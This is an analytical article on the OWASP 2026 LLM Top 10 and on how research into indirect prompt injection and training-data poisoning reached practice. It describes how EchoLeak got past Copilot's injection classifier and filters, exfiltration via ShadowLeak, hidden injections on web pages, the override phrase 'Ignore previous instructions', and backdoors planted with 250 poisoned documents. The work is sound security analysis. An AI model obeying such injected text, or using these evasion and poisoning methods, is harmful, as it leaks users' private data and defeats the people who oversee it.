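#### Databases that favour other problems

Prompt injection fits vulnerability databases almost as badly as gradient descent did in 2020. A specific injection flaw in a product can receive a CVE number, but nobody can patch the weakness that all language models share. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query. Parameterized queries protect against SQL injection, an older attack, by sending commands and data to a database separately.

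Harm databases contain only damage that someone noticed. An injection that exploited no identifiable product flaw and caused no visible harm would therefore be missing from both kinds of database. This gap seems to explain the low count at least as well as strong defences do.

A bias towards software flaws should also have raised the count for improper output handling, which includes ordinary flaws such as a browser running code from a model's answer. That category's rank in the records alone would help test for the bias, but Invicti, Citadelo and ReversingLabs report only its combined rank.

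#### Misclassification

Random mistakes by the classifiers would probably have raised the count for prompt injection. Random errors tend to inflate small categories because there are many more records elsewhere to mislabel. For example, suppose 100 of the 6,639 records really concern prompt injection, and the classifiers mislabel 10% of all records, with the mistakes spread evenly over 11 categories. Prompt injection would lose 10 records but gain about 65 from the other categories, for a total of about 155.

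Consistently favouring consequences over causes could do the opposite. Eric describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry points on the outside, risks that make an attack worse in the middle, and three final impacts at the centre. By elimination, the impacts seem to be sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

A single attack can involve all three rings. An attacker might inject instructions through a web page, exploit an agent's unnecessary access to files and obtain private data. If a classifier has to choose one label, it may well choose the leak, because that is what the report describes. The incident would then not be counted under prompt injection, even though prompt injection started the attack. This would fit the two widest gaps between vote and data, since prompt injection, an entry point, ranked lower in the records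 than in the vote, and misinformation, an impact, ranked higher. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but someone with both rankings could check all ten risks.

OWASP's separate round-up for the first quarter of 2026 listed the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems under both excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, according to the news site Claw Times. If the 2026 data include similar cases, in which AI was the attackers' tool rather than their target, part of the count for excessive agency has little to do with the permissions developers give applications.

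The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort may matter too. They make up 14% of the total, more than the roughly 600 records each category would have if the sorted ones were divided equally among all 11. Many could be injections if victims knew what an application had done but not why.

#### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | Where to look |
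|---|---|---|
| Good defences | Many attempts but few successes, and more successes at poorly protected companies | Blocked and successful injections, by type of company |
| Under-reporting | A larger share of injections in private records than in public ones | Confidential incident reports and insurance claims |
| Database bias | Large differences between databases in the share of injections | Separate counts for each database |
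| Labelling by consequence | Many data leaks that began with an injection | A random sample that people relabel, allowing several labels per record |

Relabelling would take fairly little work. If prompt injection played a part in 10% of the records, a random sample of 400 would probably give an estimate between 7% and 13%. Data on attempts and successes is harder to obtain because guardrail vendors and large companies hold most of it.

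Outsiders could start with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries. It labels entries by OWASP and ATLAS category, though its website doesn't mention any connection to OWASP's collection. A researcher would still have to check which entries record attacks, despite the word "Incidents" in the title.

European law may also improve reporting a little. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). But the rule covers products, not how companies deploy agents, so a bank that gave its own agent too much access might have nothing to report.

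Until someone runs these tests, defenders should be careful about using the defense effect to interpret counts. If a high count means that a risk is serious and a low count means that teams are defending against it, no count could move prompt injection down the list. Whatever its count, prompt injection probably deserves a high place because researchers keep succeeding with it and more applications now give models access to tools and private data.

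OWASP's main recommendation also holds whether injections are rare or merely hard to see. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, told ReversingLabs that developers can't guarantee what a model will do but can strictly limit what it can access. A successful injection does much less damage if the agent can open only one customer's record than if it can open the whole database.

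### Misinformation, the opposite case

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident records. It finished seventh, two places higher than in the 2025 edition. The incident records carry a quarter of the weight. Under a simple weighted average of ranks, a risk that was tenth in the vote and first in the records would score 7.75, so the records can only partly offset a low vote.

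The voters may have been thinking about older chatbots, whose wrong answers a person could read and ignore. Software now acts on many answers directly. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. An agent with permission to change a working system could do more harm before anybody checked.

Voters may also have ranked misinformation low because they are security practitioners, and a model can be wrong without any attacker. They could reasonably consider false answers a serious problem for a company but not mainly one for its security team. If so, the gap between the vote and the data would come more from voters' views of what belongs on the list than from their views of what is happening.

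The choice of databases may have widened the gap. Harm databases include cases in which people acted on false information, many of which become public because outsiders can see the mistake. A company can much more easily keep a successful prompt injection private. OWASP treats the low count for prompt injection as misleading, so it should examine the high count for misinformation just as closely.

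Mend.io concludes from the gap that the most expensive failures have no attacker. The number of records doesn't show this, because a thousand small errors could cost less than one stolen database. The same objection applies to the whole method, since practitioners can consider both how often something happens and how bad it would be, while a count covers only how often someone recorded it. Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP security tool DockSec, similarly told ReversingLabs that the vote and the data measure different things.

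For triage, the two separate rankings would be more useful than the combined one. A risk that ranks high in both probably needs attention now, and a large gap between a risk's two ranks is a reason to investigate. OWASP also seems to find the gaps useful, since Invicti quotes its 2026 document that "those disagreements taught us more than the agreements did."

### Who votes and who sponsors

OWASP describes its contributors as hundreds of AI security experts. The wider project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, but members need not be experts or voters. Even hundreds of voters may share the same mistakes if they have read the same research and attended the same conferences. Tay seems to have been a similar shared influence on the 2020 interviews, in which poisoning received the most votes.

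Many of the people and companies involved sell security products or advice. Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. His co-lead, Rock Lambros, runs the security firm RockCyber. Trend Micro describes itself as a Gold Sponsor of the project in *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* In September 2026, OWASP announced four more sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo.

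The same announcement promotes a directory of AI security products and includes endorsements from several vendors. In one, Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity argues that excessive agency's third place "tells enterprises where to start". SC Media, which also covered the new list, discloses that it produced its article in partnership with OWASP.

None of this shows that sponsors influenced the ranking. A more likely problem is that people who sell or build defences against a particular attack come to see it as the most important one. They may be right, because their work gives them information that others lack. The new edition's advice doesn't suit every vendor, since it relies less on making models resist manipulation, which is part of what guardrail vendors sell.

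Expert judgment still makes sense when few incidents are on record. Practitioners know about incidents that their employers never published, and they can recognise a dangerous change in a product before anyone gets hurt. If OWASP had waited for data in 2023, developers would have had no list while they were building their first LLM applications. MITRE faced the same choice with its first matrix in 2020.

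However, the leads' worry about a noisy year applies more to bias than to chance. With 6,639 records, chance alone would probably move a category of 600 by no more than about 50 in either direction. Missing reports and inconsistent labels are bigger problems, and collecting more records won't necessarily fix them. They also affect some risks more than others, so there is no obvious reason to give the data the same 25% weight in every category. The data could deserve more weight for a well-documented risk and less for one that is rarely reported publicly.

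The influence of vendors is easier to test. OWASP could ask voters where they work and compare the ranking with and without votes from people whose employers sell AI security. If prompt injection and excessive agency kept their places without those votes, the sponsors' interests would matter much less to anyone using the list.

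## 2023 to 2026: two research findings followed from paper to practice

In February 2023, two research groups published warnings about text that an attacker plants where an AI system will read it. One studied indirect prompt injection, in which a language model reads the text while working for a user. The other studied web training data, where planted text can affect a model long before anyone uses it. Defenders and attackers have since done much more with the first finding than with the second.

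### An attacker with no access to the model

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who has no account with the application and knows almost nothing about its model. The attacker only has to put text where the application will look, such as a web page, an email or a software package's documentation. Greshake and colleagues argued that the low cost and skill required gave criminals an economic reason to try it. Apruzzese's group later applied the same test of economic motive to the whole field.

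The researchers tried the attack in three settings. They built mock chat applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated email, search and memory, and fed them prepared content. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that read pages stored on their own computer. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They never put an injection on the public web, because other people's chatbots might have read it.

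The paper demonstrates many attacks but gives no success rates. These would depend on what users asked first and how convincing the model remained over a long conversation, so the researchers left that measurement to others. They report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they kept the spelling mistakes to show how little skill was needed. They also wanted to test Microsoft 365 Copilot but couldn't get access. Two years later, the company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in that product.

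### From six kinds of harm to a technique number

Greshake and colleagues sorted their attacks by the harm caused: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. They expected this classification to last longer than a list of techniques, which would change as models improved.

MITRE instead organises ATLAS by technique. Kiribuchi and colleagues map prompt injection to four ATLAS entries: prompt injection itself (AML.T0051), jailbreaking, extracting an application's hidden instructions, and planting text in a document store that the model searches.

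ATLAS had an ID for prompt injection, AML.T0051, by July 2024, when Cisco used it in a threat roundup. But an analyst who sees only the ID can't tell whether the attacker had an account, which of the six harms followed, or how many attempts the attack took.

OWASP acted faster and put prompt injection first in its 2023 list. The entry covers both direct injection, in which a customer misuses a chatbot, and indirect injection, in which someone else attacks the customer. Its title doesn't distinguish the two, so developers have to read the entry to work out which attacker to worry about.

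### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's researchers found that an outside attacker could make Copilot send them private data by emailing an employee a message that Copilot later retrieved. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May and published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June.

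*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, that also began with an email and ended with private data in a link, though the victim had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had a route that needed no click. Google's Adam Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that a company can't solve this kind of problem once and move on.

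Microsoft had already built several defences against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy limited which websites could supply images. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025), who led the research team, explains how Aim got past all of them. The classifier missed the email because the instructions in it read like a request to the employee. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of good data from real injections for training such classifiers. Cisco faces the same shortage when it trains its own detectors.

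The CVE record names a product, which CERT/CC could not do for gradient descent in 2020. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both records describe an attack over a network that needs no privileges and no action by the user.

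Neither score was much help to customers deciding what to patch, because Microsoft's fix required nothing from them. Ravia believes no setting could have prevented the attack before the fix. The CVE was still good evidence of what an assistant with access to a company's email can leak.

The OWASP categories don't settle how to describe the flaw either. Ravia files it under three of them, while Reddy and Gujral assign its steps to at least five. Ravia wants narrower categories, and compares the situation to buffer overflows, an old family of software flaws. Once engineers had a separate name for one type, stack overflows, they could build a defence specifically for it. He proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

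In their full title, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but they report no evidence that anyone used it in the wild. As in the first ATLAS case studies, researchers attacked a real target. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* says only that Microsoft reported no known exploitation, a weaker claim that is probably safer to repeat.

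In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT, a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from the user's inbox to an attacker. Victims might not have known, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and the outgoing request might never have appeared in their browsers or their employers' logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

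### What attackers have tried

By 2026, people were putting hostile injections on public websites. In a study published that April, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, had a language model judge the intent of each passage, and then checked the results by hand.

Most of the initial matches were harmless texts about prompt injection, such as research papers and security blogs. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to make chatbots recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were written to steal data, and others to delete files on the reader's computer. Google published one example of a deletion attempt, which it judged unlikely to work.

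Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the number of pages behind that figure, so the absolute increase is unknown. More importantly for this comparison, Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that few criminals had put that research to use on the open web.

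But this method would have missed some of the most sophisticated attacks. Google started from known phrases, and the security company Forcepoint also relied on patterns such as "Ignore previous instructions" in a study released the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Aim's email contained no such phrase and would have travelled through private mail, which a web archive doesn't collect. The scan is therefore good evidence that crude injections exist, but it is much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

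Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest case of a criminal purpose in December 2025. A scam page advertising military glasses at a fake discount contained 24 hidden injections, all apparently meant to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. In March 2026 Unit 42 described 22 techniques it had seen attackers use to write or hide injections, and concluded that attackers were actively weaponising the method.

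But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this trick working on a deployed ad checker. It also rated the severity of injections by the attacker's intent, because defenders could rarely tell which ones succeeded. Under that scheme, a command to delete a database is critical even if no model would obey it. Google's researchers thought the same kind of command was unlikely to succeed. An analyst should probably ask about both intent and likelihood of success before raising an alarm.

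Later reports point to money as a motive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

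People who aren't criminals also inject prompts. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, a practice it had used to combat abuse. A detection rule would have been right to flag those prompts, so the number of such detections doesn't show how many criminals are injecting prompts.

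### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues wrote the second paper of February 2023, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*. The eight included Hyrum Anderson and Will Pearce, who had both worked on the divide between research and practice since its early days. The group concluded that an attacker could feasibly change public web content that developers collect for training. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

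This left open how much text an attacker would need to change. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker would poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison. Souly's team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data.

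They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

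The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. To test this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. By the end of training, 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A 0.1% share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The team tested no amounts between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 isn't an exact threshold.

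Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. Here the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

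The result is strong evidence against measuring this risk by percentages, but much weaker evidence that somebody could plant a dangerous backdoor in a leading commercial model. The backdoors planted during initial training produced gibberish or switched the language from English to German, and more complex behaviour may take more documents. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that follows, and earlier studies of that question were inconclusive. They also put their documents straight into the training data, where a developer's filters couldn't remove them, and they state that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack.

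The study also reports no confirmed malicious poisoning of a production language model. Its argument that poisoning is practical rests on experiments and on the feasibility work by Carlini's group. The result was publicly visible when Twitter users poisoned Tay, but Souly and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried.

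### How long each step took

| Step | Indirect prompt injection | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting paper | February 2023 | February 2023 |
| Catalogue entry | By July 2024, so at most 17 months later | October 2020, 28 months before the paper |
| OWASP list | First in 2023 | Third in 2023 |
| CVE | June 2025 (EchoLeak), so at most 28 months later | None from the 2025 study, which identified no flawed product |
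| Use by attackers | Attempt reported in December 2025, 34 months later, with no confirmed success | No confirmed malicious case in the 2025 study |

For prompt injection, the times to the catalogue entry and the CVE are upper limits, because an earlier ATLAS record or CVE may exist. The 34-month figure is the time to the scam page and excludes harmless uses, which began almost at once. Greshake and colleagues had already heard of people who put instructions for chatbots on their personal web pages.

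Poisoning was in the catalogue before either study because the general idea was old. MITRE and Microsoft included it in their first matrix, and Kiribuchi and colleagues link data poisoning to five ATLAS entries. The finding that an attacker needs 250 documents instead of 155,000 doesn't require a new name or number for any of those entries. ATLAS's maturity levels don't reflect the smaller number of documents either, because they grade the type of evidence.

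OWASP moved data and model poisoning down from fourth to fifth in its ranking in August 2026, ten months after the study that made poisoning look easier. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a rank is relative and excessive agency had overtaken it. But a reader who followed only the list would have seen poisoning become slightly less important and would not have learned that the estimated effort it required had fallen sharply.

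### Details that disappear along the way

#### What access the attacker needs

In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for EchoLeak, the attacker can't query Copilot but can send an email that passes the spam filter, and the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. Someone responsible for a different assistant can quickly compare it with this description. If the assistant never reads outside text, this attacker can't reach it. The technique number and the OWASP rank are the same whether or not an assistant reads outside text.

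Poisoning research had long relied on a misleading assumption about access. The survey by Grosse's group found that few companies gave outsiders control over as much training data as most papers assumed, so an analyst could reasonably have concluded that poisoning was impractical. Souly and colleagues' result removed much of the basis for that conclusion for language models trained on web text, so the analyst needed to know which part of the threat model had changed.

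#### What a success depends on

EchoLeak requires the victim to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the attacker's email, so "zero-click" and "no user interaction" are accurate only in the sense that the victim never has to open a link. Ravia admits that an email about one subject would seldom be retrieved, so his team wrote one that covered many, but he doesn't say how often it worked.

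As with repeated jailbreak attempts, an attack with a small chance of success per question can become likely to succeed over weeks of use. A researcher could accurately report either a low success rate per question or a high one per victim, and a defender who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge the risk.

The attack also works only if the 250 documents reach the training data. If a developer's filters removed 90% of them at random, an attacker would have to plant about 2,500, which is still far fewer than 155,000. If the filters detected gibberish, they might remove all of them.

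#### What didn't work

Greshake and colleagues found that injections against code completion were very sensitive to the surrounding text and much less effective inside larger programs. A team that maintains a coding assistant would want to know this, or at least that someone should retest it on newer models. A technique number or a top-ten ranking can't convey that detail.

Souly and colleagues reported two negative results that matter for defence. Poisoning with 100 documents failed, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the team had planted it. The second result suggests a possible countermeasure, though the researchers had too few cases to say when it would work. People who hear only that 250 documents can poison a model will probably assume the damage is permanent.

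#### How the attacker got there

Aim's researchers went through four versions of their attack. The first needed the victim to click. The second didn't, but Microsoft's browser policy blocked it. The third got around the policy only if the victim accepted an invitation to a website, and the fourth required no action from the victim. A vendor could write a signature for the fourth email in an afternoon. The signature would stop anyone who copied that email, but not an attacker who kept revising the attack to get past each obstacle, as Aim did.

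In 2023, Greshake and colleagues noticed another weakness of saved examples: the same injected instruction produced different harmful text each time. They sometimes gave Bing Chat only a goal, such as persuading the user to follow a link, and the model generated its own arguments. In one session, it adapted its approach after the conversation revealed that the user was a journalist.

MITRE's partners have started to preserve more of the method. Cunningham and Dotter report that they wrote scenarios for testing prompt injection on company chatbots, with code that lets the user choose the model. They plan to release the code publicly. A team that runs an attack against its own system can learn things it couldn't learn from a catalogue entry. The scenarios still repeat attacks that somebody wrote down, so the team would have to vary them to imitate a persistent attacker.

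### When the short version is enough

Leaving out detail does little harm when every version of an attack calls for the same response, and a short summary may then be more useful to a busy team than the papers. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the 2024 Copilot flaw differ in their technical steps, but each needed text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send that data out. A developer who removes any one of the three from an assistant stops all of these attacks, and doesn't need to know how Aim got past a particular filter.

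The short version misleads when the right response depends on what it omits. A company that trains models on web pages and a bank that rents a model both see "Data poisoning, fifth place", but they need to respond differently. The company can screen its data and look for backdoors, while the bank, which can't inspect the training data, can mainly ask its supplier what checks were run and limit what the model is allowed to do. A vendor that writes detection rules also needs the variations and failed attempts that a manager can safely ignore.

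Much of the missing information would fit in a line or two. For EchoLeak, a useful note might read, "The attacker must be able to email an employee, and the employee must use Copilot. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there are no known victims." For the poisoning study, it might read, "Poisoning worked with 250 documents but not with 100, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its survival after safety training is untested."
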